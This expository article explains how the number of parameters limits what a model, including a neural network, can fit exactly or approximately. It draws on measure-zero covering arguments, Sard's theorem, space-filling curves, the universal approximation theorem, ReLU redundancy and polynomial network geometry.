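# How the number of parameters limits what a model can fit

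## Parameters, targets and three meanings of fitting

A parametric model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Fitting the model means choosing those numbers so that its output matches some data. A straight line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope, while the neural networks behind large language models have billions. Approximation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones, including how the number of parameters limits what a model can match. That limit depends a good deal on what counts as a match.

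In the spring of 1953, Freeman Dyson showed Enrico Fermi some calculations of how mesons scatter off protons. The numbers agreed well with Fermi's own measurements. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters had gone into them, and Dyson said four. According to Dyson (2004), Fermi replied that his friend John von Neumann used to say "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and that a fifth would let him wiggle the trunk. In a spoken version on Web of Stories, an archive of interviews, Fermi adds that the numerical agreement does not impress him. He was right to doubt it, because the theory had matched the data despite leaving out quarks, which nobody had yet discovered.

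Several people have since tried to draw the elephant. Mayer, Khairy and Howard (2010), in *Drawing an elephant with four complex parameters*, traced an outline, wrote its coordinates as sums of sines and cosines, and kept only the largest terms. An attempt in 1975 had needed about 30 terms, but they encoded theirs in four complex numbers. Each complex number consists of two real numbers, so Jin and Yuan (2024), in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, count eight parameters, or twenty with the coefficients that are zero. Their own elephant faces the viewer, and its outline is a constant radius plus four cosine waves. They count this as four non-zero parameters, although the constant and, in effect, the choice of which four waves to keep also come from the drawing.

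The number of trainable parameters, W, must include every number that a person or a training procedure chooses anew for each target. It also matters that von Neumann's elephant was a single target because, as Jin and Yuan remark, anyone may define an "elephant curve" and then draw it with no parameters at all. Fitting becomes difficult when the same formula has to match any given drawing.

### The map from parameters to targets

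A target is the function or list of output values that a model has to match. *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow* (Yarotsky, 2024) treats a model as a map from W-dimensional parameter space into a space of targets. The map sends each setting of the W parameters to a single point, which represents the model's outputs on all the inputs. Together, these points form the model's reachable set.

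The target space has dimension d, the number of independent real numbers needed to specify one target. With N training examples and one real output for each, a target is a list of N independent numbers, so d = N. With k outputs per example, d = Nk, so for a model that assigns ten scores to each of 60,000 images, d = 600,000. The number of pixels in each image is the input dimension, n, which does not affect d.

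If the target is a function on a continuum of inputs, such as every x between 0 and 1, then d is infinite, because fixing the function's values at any finite number of points leaves its values elsewhere undetermined. Restricting the targets can make d finite. Polynomials of degree at most q in n variables need at most (n+q)!/(n! q!) coefficients, so cubics in ten variables have a target dimension of 286, even though each is defined at infinitely many inputs.

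A small case shows the whole arrangement. Take the line y = a + bx and the three inputs 0, 1 and 2. The model has W = 2 parameters, and its outputs are

(y₁, y₂, y₃) = (a, a + b, a + 2b).

A target here is any list of three numbers, so d = 3. Whatever a and b are, the middle output is the average of the outer two, so y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ = 0. The outputs that the two parameters can produce therefore form a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space, and the target (0, 1, 0) is not on it. With a third parameter, the model y = a + bx + cx² can produce every point in the space. For example, the curve y = 2x − x² fits (0, 1, 0) exactly.

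*Best k-layer neural network approximations* (Lim, Michałek and Qi, 2019) shows that, for linear models of this kind, the dimension of the reachable set is the rank of the matrix whose rows are the inputs, with a column of ones added. The rank is the largest number of columns of which none is a combination of the others. For the three inputs above, the rank is 2. If all three inputs were the same number, the rank would be 1 and the plane would shrink to a line.

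Jin and Yuan's elephant can be described the same way. They sampled 100 points from their drawing. An outline measured at 100 fixed angles is a list of 100 radii, so d = 100. Varying the four wave heights and a constant produces a five-dimensional flat sheet in that 100-dimensional space. The elephant lies near the sheet because Jin and Yuan chose the waves to suit it, and another drawing would lie near it only by luck.

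### Hitting a target, approaching it, finding it

The claim that a model can fit a target has three possible meanings. The first is that some parameter setting produces the target exactly. The second is weaker: for any tolerance, however small, some setting comes within it. The third is that gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest, reaches a fit from its starting point.

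For the line on three inputs, the three claims are either all true or all false for any given target. If the target lies on the plane, some line fits it exactly, and gradient descent finds that line because the squared error is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. If the target lies off the plane, every line misses it by at least the target's distance from the plane. For example, the nearest reachable point to (0, 1, 0) is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), about 0.82 away, and training converges to the flat line that produces it.

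With curved models, one of the claims can hold while another fails. An example is the one-parameter model 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) on the two inputs −1 and 1, with the target (0, 1). At w = 10 the outputs are about 0.00005 and 0.99995, and increasing w brings them arbitrarily close to the target, but no finite w produces exactly 0 and 1.

Training can also fail when an exact fit exists. Suppose a model has one parameter w, its output is w³ − 3w, and the target is 10. The output equals the target when w is about 2.61. But gradient descent with very small steps, starting from w = 0, decreases w, because near zero a smaller w raises the output. It stops at w = −1, where the output is 2 and the slope is zero. Here W = d = 1, so the failure is not caused by a shortage of parameters.

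Describing how much of a target space a model can fit requires two notions of size, one for exact fitting and one for near fitting. The notion for exact fitting is measure. A perfectly thin line across a sheet of paper has length but no area, so a dart with a perfectly sharp point, thrown at random, has probability zero of landing on it. A set like this has measure zero. The plane in the example has measure zero in three-dimensional space. If you draw three outputs at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that the middle one is exactly the average of the other two is zero, even though infinitely many such targets exist.

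Density corresponds to approximate fitting. A set is dense if, for every target and every tolerance, some member of the set lies within that tolerance of the target. The thin line on the paper is not dense, because most of the sheet is a visible distance away from it.

The line fails on both counts, but a set with no volume can still be dense. The standard example is the rational numbers, which are the fractions of whole numbers. They are dense in the number line. For example, 3.14, 3.1415 and 3.141592 are all fractions, and longer decimals get as close to π as anyone likes without equalling it. Yet the fractions have measure zero. They can be put in one endless list. If we cover the first with an interval of length 0.01, the second with one of length 0.005, the third with one of length 0.0025, and so on, the intervals cover every fraction and their lengths add up to at most 0.02. Starting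 with a shorter interval makes the total as small as we like, so the fractions themselves take up no length. Conversely, the left half of a sheet of paper has area but is not dense in the sheet, because nothing in it comes near the right-hand edge.

A model could therefore come arbitrarily close to every target while matching almost none of them exactly. Such models exist, some with a single parameter, but they are very different from the ones people normally train.

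### Networks and the universal approximation theorem

The models that people do train are mostly neural networks. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build them from neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight, adds the products and a further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the activation function. Common choices are the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In a feedforward network the neurons stand in layers and each layer feeds only the next. The width is the number of neurons in a layer; the depth is the number of hidden layers, those between input and output. (Some writers count the output layer as well.) The weights and biases are the parameters. With one hidden layer of width m and a single output, the network computes

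G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + αₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

which takes W = m(n + 2) numbers, or 500 for a hundred neurons and three inputs.

The best-known result about these sums is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for any continuous σ that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. For any continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube and any tolerance ε > 0, there are a width m and a choice of weights and biases for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube. In other words, the functions that one-hidden-layer networks compute are dense in the continuous functions on the cube. The theorem does not promise exact representation, which Cybenko wrote "is asking for too much". Popular summaries often claim it anyway. Even Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural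 Network Models*, states the theorem correctly but then writes that such a network "can represent any continuous function" given enough hidden units.

The order of the quantifiers in Cybenko's theorem matters for parameter counting. The function and the tolerance are chosen first, and the width depends on both, with no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights. The theorem therefore describes the collection of networks of every width, and does not establish what a network of some fixed width can approximate. Similarly, the set of all fractions is dense in the number line, but the fractions with denominators up to 100 leave gaps.

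Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, give a simple construction that shows how the number of neurons grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. It approximates a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds C in absolute value, using neurons that each switch from 0 to 1 at some point. The interval is cut into C/ε equal pieces (rounding up), with one neuron switching on at the start of each. Each neuron's output weight is the change in f since the previous cut, so the network equals f at every cut and stays flat in between. Since f changes by at most ε over one piece, the error never exceeds ε. With C = 2, a tolerance of 0.1 takes 20 neurons and a tolerance of 0.001 takes 2,000. With more inputs the pieces become small cubes, and ten per side in ten dimensions makes ten billion. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need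 "astronomical numbers of terms". The width can stay fixed, since by results that Mukherjee and Talukdar review, ReLU networks of width n + 1 can approximate any continuous function on the n-dimensional cube as closely as desired. But then the depth has to grow without limit, and the parameter count grows with it.

More parameters do not help with every activation function. Mukherjee and Talukdar also state the exact condition, which Moshe Leshno and colleagues published in 1993: a continuous activation function gives density if and only if it is not a polynomial. For example, if σ(z) = z², a network with one hidden layer and one input is a sum of squared linear expressions, so its graph is at best a parabola, however many neurons it has.

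Ordinary networks of a fixed size can also approach a target that they can't fit exactly. Lim and colleagues describe a ReLU network with 12 weights and biases and a target of six input points with two outputs each, so W = d = 12. The error can be made as close to zero as one likes but never zero, and the weights grow without bound as the error approaches zero. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves a similar result for every activation function in practical use. When error is measured as an average, networks of a fixed size can approach some functions that they can't equal, and their weights again grow without bound.

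The theorem also does not guarantee that training will succeed. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result at about the same time and reasonably concluded that when a network fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. Proofs of universal approximation construct suitable parameters or show that they exist, but as Yarotsky points out, they do not guarantee that gradient descent will find those parameters. He adds that the danger of getting stuck grows as the number of parameters falls, which is one reason practitioners favour large networks, often with more parameters than training examples.

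## Why a model with too few parameters misses almost every target exactly

The line on three inputs reaches only a plane, which has no volume in three-dimensional space. A neural network's outputs bend and fold as the weights change, so its reachable set is more like a crumpled sheet, and it is less obvious that such a sheet can't fill the space. Badger and Palmer (2026), in *Space-filling surfaces*, compare the problem with crumpling real paper, which brings pairs of points closer together and never moves them farther apart. A sheet with no thickness can't fill a solid that way, even if it can also stretch by up to some fixed factor. A short argument with boxes proves this in any number of dimensions.

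### Covering the reachable set with boxes

A map is Lipschitz if some fixed number L limits how much it stretches: when two parameter settings are a distance r apart, their outputs are at most Lr apart. The argument is simplest if the distance between two lists of numbers means the largest difference in any one place. (Ordinary straight-line distance changes only the constants.)

Suppose that a model has W parameters, each between 0 and 1, and that the target dimension d is larger than W. Cut the range of each parameter into k equal pieces. This divides the cube of parameter settings into k^W cells with sides of length 1/k. Two settings in the same cell differ by at most 1/k, so their outputs differ by at most L/k, and all the outputs from one cell fit into a d-dimensional box with sides of length L/k. One such box per cell covers the whole reachable set, and the total volume of the boxes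 is

k^W · (L/k)^d = L^d · k^(W−d).

Because W is less than d, the exponent W − d is negative and the total volume of the boxes shrinks towards zero as k grows. The reachable set does not depend on k, so it fits inside boxes whose total volume is as small as we like, which means it has measure zero. A model with a larger L needs a finer grid to get below a given volume, but its reachable set still has measure zero.

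For the line, the outputs are (a, a + b, a + 2b). Changing a and b by 1/k each moves the last output by 3/k and the others by less, so L = 3 and the total volume is at most 27/k. With k = 100, there are 10,000 boxes with a total volume of at most 0.27, and with k equal to a million, the total is at most 0.000027. Adding a third parameter, as in y = a + bx + cx², raises L to 7 and the number of cells to k³. The bound is then 343 for every k, so it no longer shows that the model misses targets, and the parabola does in fact reach every target.

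A Lipschitz model with too few parameters always misses almost every target, but a model with plenty of parameters can still do so too, for instance if its outputs depend only on the sum of the parameters. In the earlier example with 600,000 image scores, even a network with 599,999 parameters misses almost all targets, just as a network with ten parameters does, although it may well come much closer to them.

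### From one cube to every parameter setting

The argument also works when weights can lie outside the range 0 to 1, because we can divide parameter space into an infinite sequence of unit cubes and apply the argument to each one. For any ε > 0, we can cover the outputs from the first cube with boxes of total volume ε/2, those from the second with boxes of total volume ε/4, and so on, so that all the boxes together have a volume of at most ε. The constant L can differ from cube to cube, so the model only has to be Lipschitz on each bounded region, which we call locally Lipschitz.

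Neural networks need this weaker condition because they multiply parameters together. In the product αw, a change of 0.01 in w changes the result by 0.01α, so no single L works for every α. On a bounded region, α is bounded, so one L works throughout the region. The ten common activation functions that Petersen and colleagues list, including the ReLU and the logistic function, are all Lipschitz. Sums, products and compositions of locally Lipschitz functions are also locally Lipschitz, so the result holds for feedforward networks of any depth that use these activations. The covering argument doesn't use derivatives, so it applies even though the ReLU has no derivative at zero.

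If the model has continuous derivatives, it is locally Lipschitz, because a continuous derivative is bounded on a closed cube. PSU's *Geometry and Topology II* (2005), a set of university lecture notes, proves this case differently, by giving the model d − W extra parameters that don't affect its output. The original parameter space is then a flat slice of a d-dimensional space, with no volume, and a continuously differentiable map between two spaces of equal dimension sends sets without volume to sets without volume. The notes also point out that the missed targets are therefore dense. Even the smallest ball has some volume, so every reachable target has unreachable ones arbitrarily close to it.

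Mathematicians often cite a more general result here, Sard's theorem, which states that the critical values of a sufficiently smooth map have measure zero. A critical value is the output at a critical point, which is a parameter setting where small changes in the parameters cannot move the output in all d directions. For example, the model w³ − 3w has critical points at w = −1 and w = 1, where its slope is zero, and its only critical values are 2 and −2. Small changes in W parameters can move the output in at most W independent directions, so every setting is critical when W is less than d. The whole reachable set then consists of critical values and has measure zero.

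The smoothness that the theorem requires depends on the two dimensions. Sard (1942), in *The measure of the critical values of differentiable maps*, needed only one continuous derivative when W is at most d, but W − d + 1 of them when W is larger. He showed that this second requirement cannot be relaxed by using a strange example of Hassler Whitney's. It is a function of two variables, with continuous first derivatives, that takes every value from 0 to 1 along a path on which its slope is zero at every point. Models with too few parameters are on the easy side of the theorem. (Sard's own definition of a critical point was narrower. It counted only settings where the number of independent directions falls below the smaller of W and d.)

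### Packing many dimensions into one number

Without any limit on stretching, the conclusion is false. Georg Cantor proved in 1878 that a line contains exactly as many points as a plane, or as a space of any finite dimension. Interleaving decimal digits gives the idea. To store the pair (0.123, 0.456) in one number, write their digits alternately, as 0.142536. To decode it, read off the odd-numbered digits for the first coordinate and the even-numbered ones for the second. A one-parameter model that decodes its parameter in this way, with infinitely many digits, hits every target in the square exactly. (Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, and a perfect one-to-one matching has to deal with these separately.)

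The decoder is discontinuous. The parameter 0.499999 decodes to (0.499, 0.999), while 0.5 decodes to (0.5, 0), so changing the parameter by one millionth moves the second output from 0.999 to 0.

Giuseppe Peano showed in 1890 that jumps are not necessary by constructing a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. David Hilbert published a simpler one the following year. His construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into four quarters and the square into four smaller squares, and assigns consecutive quarters to neighbouring squares. It then divides each quarter and each small square into four again, and repeats the process forever. After m rounds there are 4^m intervals, each assigned to a square of width 1/2^m. Each parameter value lies in a nested sequence of intervals, and the corresponding squares shrink to a single point, which is the output.

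The stretching in this map grows without limit. After ten rounds, an interval about a millionth long covers a square about a thousandth wide, so some distances are stretched by a factor of about a thousand. After twenty rounds the factor is about a million. No other curve that fills the square can avoid this, because the covering argument shows that a locally Lipschitz curve has zero area. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, applies the same reasoning to models that generate all the weights of a network from a few numbers. Joining Peano curves that fill larger and larger cubes gives a continuous generator that can produce every possible setting of the weights from a single number, but no locally Lipschitz generator can do this for a network with more than one weight. Zhang concludes that counting the numbers chosen for each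 target means little unless the generator is also restricted.

A map can stretch distances without limit and still fail to fill the space. The Hölder condition bounds the stretching by requiring that two parameter settings a distance r apart have outputs at most H·r^α apart, for some constant H and some exponent α between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 gives the Lipschitz condition, and a smaller exponent allows more stretching at short distances. Hilbert's curve in d dimensions has exponent 1/d. *Extensible grids* (2014) gives H = 2√(d+3) for this curve and notes that it has no derivative anywhere.

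Badger and Palmer repeat the covering argument under this condition. The boxes now have sides of length H/k^α, and their total volume is H^d · k^(W−αd), which tends to zero when α > W/d. So a two-parameter model with three outputs misses almost every target if its exponent is above 2/3. In 1988 Vladimir Arnold asked whether a map with exponent exactly 2/3 could carry a square onto a cube. Badger and Palmer, and independently Shchepin (2026), in *On Space-Filling Surfaces*, proved that it can. They also constructed maps from W dimensions onto d with exponent exactly W/d, for every W less than d, so the measure-zero result stops being true at that exponent.

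The obvious approach, adapting Hilbert's construction to match small squares with small cubes, failed. Shchepin found a suitable first step by computer, with 64 of each, but later proved that no self-similar map of this kind exists. The successful constructions start from a fractal set in the plane with dimension 3/2, which a single parameter can trace with exponent 2/3. Two parameters trace two independent points on this set, so the pair ranges over a three-dimensional set in four-dimensional space. A linear map then projects this set into ordinary space, where its image contains a solid cube.

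These maps are very unlike any model that people train. Encoding all 600,000 image scores in one parameter by interleaving digits would take 600,000 decimal places just to store the first decimal place of each score.

### Targets with infinitely many dimensions

When the target is a function on a continuum of inputs, d is infinite and the covering argument fails because such spaces have no useful notion of volume. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke give a short proof of this in *Prevalence*. Take the space of continuous functions on an interval, where the distance between two functions is the largest gap between their graphs. Suppose that some notion of volume does not change when a set shifts, and that it gives a finite volume to the ball of radius 1 around the zero function. This ball contains infinitely many functions that each have a single bump of height ½, with no two bumps overlapping. Any two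 of these functions are ½ apart, so the balls of radius ¼ around them do not overlap, and they all lie inside the original ball. These smaller balls are shifted copies of one another, so they have equal volumes, and infinitely many equal volumes can have a finite sum only if each is zero. An infinite sequence of balls of radius ¼ covers the entire space, so the entire space would also have volume zero.

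René Baire's theorem of 1899 gives a way to call a set small without measuring its volume. A set is nowhere dense if every ball contains a smaller ball that avoids the set. A plane in three-dimensional space is an example. A set is meagre if it is the union of a list of nowhere dense sets, even an endless list. Baire proved that in a complete space (one with no missing limit points), a meagre set cannot fill any ball. The continuous functions form such a space, so we can reasonably treat its meagre subsets as topologically negligible.

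The reachable set of every continuous model with finitely many parameters is meagre. We can again cut parameter space into closed, bounded cubes. Each cube is compact, so every infinite sequence of points in it has a subsequence converging to a point of the cube. Continuous maps preserve compactness, so the outputs from each cube form a compact set of functions. A compact set of functions cannot contain a ball, because every ball contains infinitely many bump functions at a fixed distance from one another, and no subsequence of those converges. Compact sets are also closed, so each one is nowhere dense, and the reachable set is a countable union of these sets. The result covers ordinary networks with a Lipschitz activation function, because Petersen and colleagues prove that the map from weights to functions is continuous for them.

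This argument uses only continuity, so it also applies to models that use Peano's trick. A continuous one-parameter model can reach every point of a million-dimensional space, but no continuous model with finitely many parameters can reach every continuous function. A discontinuous model can, even with one parameter, because a continuous function is determined by its values at the fractions. Those values form an infinite list of numbers, and a more elaborate version of Cantor's interleaving stores such a list in one number.

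Allowing networks of any finite size still leaves almost every target without an exact fit. There are countably many architectures, and each contributes countably many nowhere dense sets, so the functions that all these networks compute exactly form a meagre set. This set is also dense, by the universal approximation theorem, so it resembles the fractions on the number line. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a function whose graph is made of straight pieces, so no such network, of any size, computes x² exactly on an interval.

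However, a meagre set can have a large volume. For example, removing the earlier intervals, which cover all the fractions and have a total length of at most 0.02, from the stretch from 0 to 1 leaves a set with a length of at least 0.98. This set contains no fraction, and therefore no interval, so it is nowhere dense. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sard theorem* includes a warning about this difference between meagreness and small volume. *Dynamic models with p parameters are identified by 2p+1 random features* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) lists five properties that a good definition of "generic" should have. The topological definition fails the one that requires agreement with volume in finite dimensions.

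Hunt and colleagues proposed a definition of negligible sets that agrees with measure zero in finite dimensions. They call a set shy if a random function can be drawn from some compact set so that adding it to any fixed function gives a result in the shy set with probability zero. In infinite dimensions every compact set is shy, and so is any union of countably many shy sets, so the functions computed by finite networks are negligible in this sense too.

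A ReLU network with one input computes a function whose graph is made of finitely many straight pieces. Suppose we add t·x² to any continuous function f, where t is a random number between 0 and 1. If two different values of t both gave such a graph, the difference between the two functions would also have one. But that difference is a nonzero multiple of x², whose graph is curved. So at most one value of t gives a function that some ReLU network can compute, and the chance of drawing that value is zero.

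### Targets that are not generic

An exact fit can still be likely for targets from some sources. *Prevalence of ρ-irregularity and related properties* (2020) observes that the functions produced by any one probability distribution form a shy set if the space is separable, as the space of continuous functions on an interval is. If the targets are generated by a network with random weights, a second network of the same architecture can fit all of them exactly. Exact fits can also be likely in finite dimensions. If y is a linear function of x, its values at x = 0, 1 and 2 lie on the plane of outputs that a line can produce, so a line fits them exactly even though the plane has no volume.

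Laws of this kind are common in science. An object in a vacuum falls a distance of ½gt², so one parameter, g, fits any number of perfect measurements. But real measurements contain errors. If these errors are independent and each comes from a continuous distribution, the measured target lies off the reachable set with probability one, even when the law is right, because shifting a set of measure zero gives another set of measure zero. An exact fit would be undesirable anyway, because it would also fit the errors.

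The theorems also require the model to be fixed before the target is chosen. Zhang points out that a polynomial curve can pass through every target on a finite list known in advance. For example, given a thousand drawings, each recorded as 100 radii, a smooth model with one parameter w can output the first drawing at w = 1, the second at w = 2, and so on up to the thousandth. It still misses almost every other drawing. Recorded data often come from a finite list. Scores between 0 and 1 rounded to three decimals have only 1,001 possible values each, and category labels have fewer, so the set of all possible targets is finite and has measure zero. The covering argument therefore cannot establish how many parameters such targets need.

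Having too few parameters also doesn't determine how far a model misses a target. The line can't fit (0, 1, 0) or (0, 1.000001, 2) exactly, but its closest fit is about 0.82 away from the first and less than a millionth away from the second.

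## Counting the dimension of a model's function set instead of its parameters

If a model's outputs depend only on the sum of its parameters, its reachable set is at most a curve, even if it has a million parameters. The parameter count W is therefore only an upper limit on the dimension of the reachable set. Neural networks also contain redundant parameters, and some architectures have so many redundant ones that a network with ten times more parameters than target dimensions can still fit almost none of the targets.

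### Redundant parameters in ReLU networks

The ReLU satisfies ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias therefore doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any other positive factor also works, so each hidden neuron adds a direction in parameter space along which the network's function stays the same.

Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, which computes

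ReLU(u₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + u₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c).

The network has seven parameters. By rescaling the hidden neurons, we can turn w₁ and w₂ into 1, −1 or 0 without changing the function. This leaves five parameters to choose for each of the nine combinations of w₁ and w₂, so nine five-parameter models can together produce every function the original network can. With six training examples, d = 6, and the covering argument shows that each of the nine models misses almost every target. The original network therefore does too, even though W is larger than d.

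In a deeper network we can rescale one layer after another, so with H hidden neurons the reachable set has dimension at most W − H. The correction is small when the layers are wide. If every layer has 1,000 neurons, each hidden neuron has 1,000 incoming weights and one bias, and we subtract only one from those 1,001 parameters.

Other parameters are redundant only at certain settings. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, define a measure called functional dimension that accounts for this. It uses the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every output on a chosen set of inputs, with one row per output and one column per parameter. The rank of the Jacobian is the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes can move the outputs. The functional dimension at a given setting is the highest rank that any finite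 set of inputs produces. The definition excludes settings where the kinks of the ReLU interfere with differentiation. They proved that the functional dimension never exceeds W − H and that it varies from one setting to another.

Their example is the seven-parameter network above. At some parameter settings, its graph is flat, then rises, then continues with a different slope. Two bends, two slopes and a starting height describe such a function, so the functional dimension is 5. At other settings, the outer ReLU completely hides the first neuron's effect. The output is then zero up to a single bend and a straight line after it, so the functional dimension is 2.

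On a fixed training set, the Jacobian has d rows, so its rank is at most d. If the rank equals d at some parameter setting, the outputs from nearby settings fill a small ball in target space, and a random target has some chance of an exact fit. If the rank is below d at every setting, the set of reachable outputs has measure zero, by Sard's theorem.

How close a network's dimension comes to the limit of W − H depends on the network's shape. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, some parameter settings have no redundancy beyond rescaling neurons and swapping neurons within a layer. In the paper's experiments with randomly initialised networks, the chance of starting at such a setting rose towards 1 as width increased and fell towards 0 as depth increased. So W − H is more likely to overstate the dimension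 around the starting point when a network is deep and narrow.

### Low-rank matrices

Linear networks can have far more redundancy. Suppose the target is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, so d is a million, and the model multiplies a 1,000 × 10 matrix A by a 10 × 1,000 matrix B. The two factors have 20,000 entries, and their product has rank at most 10. For any invertible 10 × 10 matrix G, replacing A by AG and B by G⁻¹B leaves the product unchanged. The 100 entries of G account for 100 redundant dimensions, so the model's function set has dimension 19,900.

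We can check this by counting the numbers needed to specify such a matrix. Ten independent columns take 10,000 numbers. Each of the other 990 columns is a combination of those ten and takes ten coefficients, which adds 9,900.

Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019) state the general rule in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*. A linear network whose narrowest layer has width r produces exactly the matrices of rank at most r. With p inputs and q outputs, these matrices form a set of dimension r(p + q − r), whatever the widths of the other hidden layers. For example, a linear network with layers of width 1,000, 5,000, 10, 5,000 and 1,000 has 10.1 million weights, about ten times the dimension of the space of all 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. But it produces the same 19,900-dimensional set as the product of two small factors, one 1,000 × 10 and the other 10 × 1,000. Low-rank fine-tuning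 of language models uses two small factors for this reason.

### Polynomial networks

For most nonlinear networks, the exact dimension is hard to calculate. It is easier when the activation function is a power, z^r, because algebraic geometry then applies. In *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025) concede that practitioners rarely use such activations, but argue that they make it possible to prove what people only suspect about networks in general.

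Without biases, each output of such a network is a polynomial whose terms all have the same total degree. A target is a list of coefficients, so d is finite. Rescaling works here too, because (cz)^r = c^r·z^r. We would therefore expect the dimension of the reachable set to be the smaller of W − H and d. An architecture is defective if the actual dimension is less than this.

The neurovariety is the set of all targets that satisfy every polynomial equation that all reachable targets satisfy. It has the same dimension as the reachable set but can be larger. An architecture is filling if its neurovariety is the whole target space. To test this, Kileel and colleagues choose random weights and calculate the rank of the Jacobian, which equals the neurovariety's dimension with probability one. If the rank equals the dimension of the target space for even one choice of weights, the architecture is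 proven to be filling.

One of the paper's examples is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons that square their inputs, and three outputs. It has ten weights, and the three quadratic polynomials it outputs together have nine coefficients. But all three outputs are weighted sums of the same two squares, so the determinant of the 3 × 3 matrix of coefficients is always zero. The reachable set has dimension 8, which is W − H, and almost every target lies outside it.

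A network can also miss almost every target when W − H equals d. For example, a network with three inputs, five hidden neurons with activation z⁴, and one output has 20 weights and five redundant rescalings, which leaves 15 parameters. A homogeneous quartic polynomial in three variables also has 15 coefficients, but the set of quartics the network can reach has dimension 14. The coefficients of a quartic, suitably scaled, form a symmetric 6 × 6 matrix. Each hidden neuron contributes a multiple of the fourth power of a linear expression, whose matrix has rank at most one. The sum of five such matrices has rank at most five, so its determinant is zero, whereas the matrices of most quartics have a nonzero determinant.

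The Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem of 1995 lists every defective case with one hidden layer and one output. Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz Theorem for Neurovarieties*, give the list:

| Inputs | Activation | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| n, at least 3 | z² | from 2 to n − 1 |
| 3 | z⁴ | 5 |
| 4 | z⁴ | 9 |
| 5 | z³ | 7 |
| 5 | z⁴ | 14 |

The squaring networks are defective because rotating the hidden neurons into one another leaves a sum of squares unchanged, and this redundancy is larger than the one from rescaling.

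For deeper networks, *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024) proves that defects disappear once the activation degree is high enough, provided that every hidden layer has at least two neurons. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) lowered the sufficient degree from roughly the square of the width to a multiple of the width. To do this, they showed that a deep network has dimension W − H if each pair of consecutive layers, treated as a small network with a restricted number of inputs, has its expected dimension. They also settled a conjecture that networks whose layers never widen have dimension W − H, under mild conditions on the degree. Massarenti and Mella found a different proof that a degree of at least twice the layer's width, minus one, is enough, so the activation z⁷ is enough for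 hidden layers of width 4.

With lower degrees, a single narrow layer can reduce the dimension by far more than the number of weights it removes. Kileel and colleagues conjectured that in a minimal filling architecture, one that would stop being filling if any hidden layer lost a neuron, the widths rise to a peak and then fall. Dao and Rodriguez (2026), in *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks*, proved this for up to two hidden layers and disproved it for deeper networks. Their main counterexample uses squaring, with widths 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Its output is a polynomial of degree 64 in two variables, with 65 coefficients, and W − H is 84.

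If the layer between the 5 and the 6 shrinks from four neurons to three, W − H is still 74, but the dimension falls to 39. The layers up to that point produce three polynomials of degree 8, with 27 coefficients in total. The later layers combine the squares of these polynomials using a quartic formula with 15 coefficients. Three rescalings are redundant, so the dimension is 27 + 15 − 3 = 39.

### Enough dimensions, but targets still out of reach

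Even a filling architecture can miss a large part of the target space. Take two inputs x and y, two hidden neurons with activation z³, and one output:

α(a₁x + a₂y)³ + β(b₁x + b₂y)³.

This architecture has six weights and two redundant rescalings, so its function set has dimension 4. The targets are the linear combinations of x³, x²y, xy² and y³, so the dimension d of the target space is also 4. Dao and Rodriguez cite this architecture as one that is filling but does not produce every target.

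Every real number has a real cube root, so we can absorb α and β into the brackets and write the output as P³ + Q³, where P and Q are linear expressions. Cubing preserves order, so P³ + Q³ is positive exactly when P + Q is positive. If y = 1, P + Q is a straight line in x, so the output changes sign at most once as x increases.

With y = 1, the target x³ − xy² changes sign three times, and it equals −6, 0.375, −0.375 and 6 at x = −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The network's output must be zero or have the wrong sign at one or more of these points, so its error there is at least 0.375. The same argument applies to every cubic with nearly the same coefficients, so the targets the network misses have positive volume and the reachable set is not dense.

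Comon and Ottaviani (2009), in *On the typical rank of real binary forms*, give the exact condition. A two-variable cubic without repeated roots is a combination of two cubes if and only if it has one real root. If it has three, it takes three cubes. With a third hidden neuron the network can therefore produce the missing target, for example as

x³ − xy² = [(2x)³ − (x + y)³ − (x − y)³] / 6.

They also show that a two-variable polynomial of degree r with r distinct real roots needs r neurons, about twice as many as a count of dimensions suggests. For degree 5, three neurons provide six dimensions, which matches the six coefficients, but the polynomials in some regions of positive volume need four neurons and those in others need five. Kileel and colleagues proved that doubling every hidden width of a filling architecture lets it reach every target.

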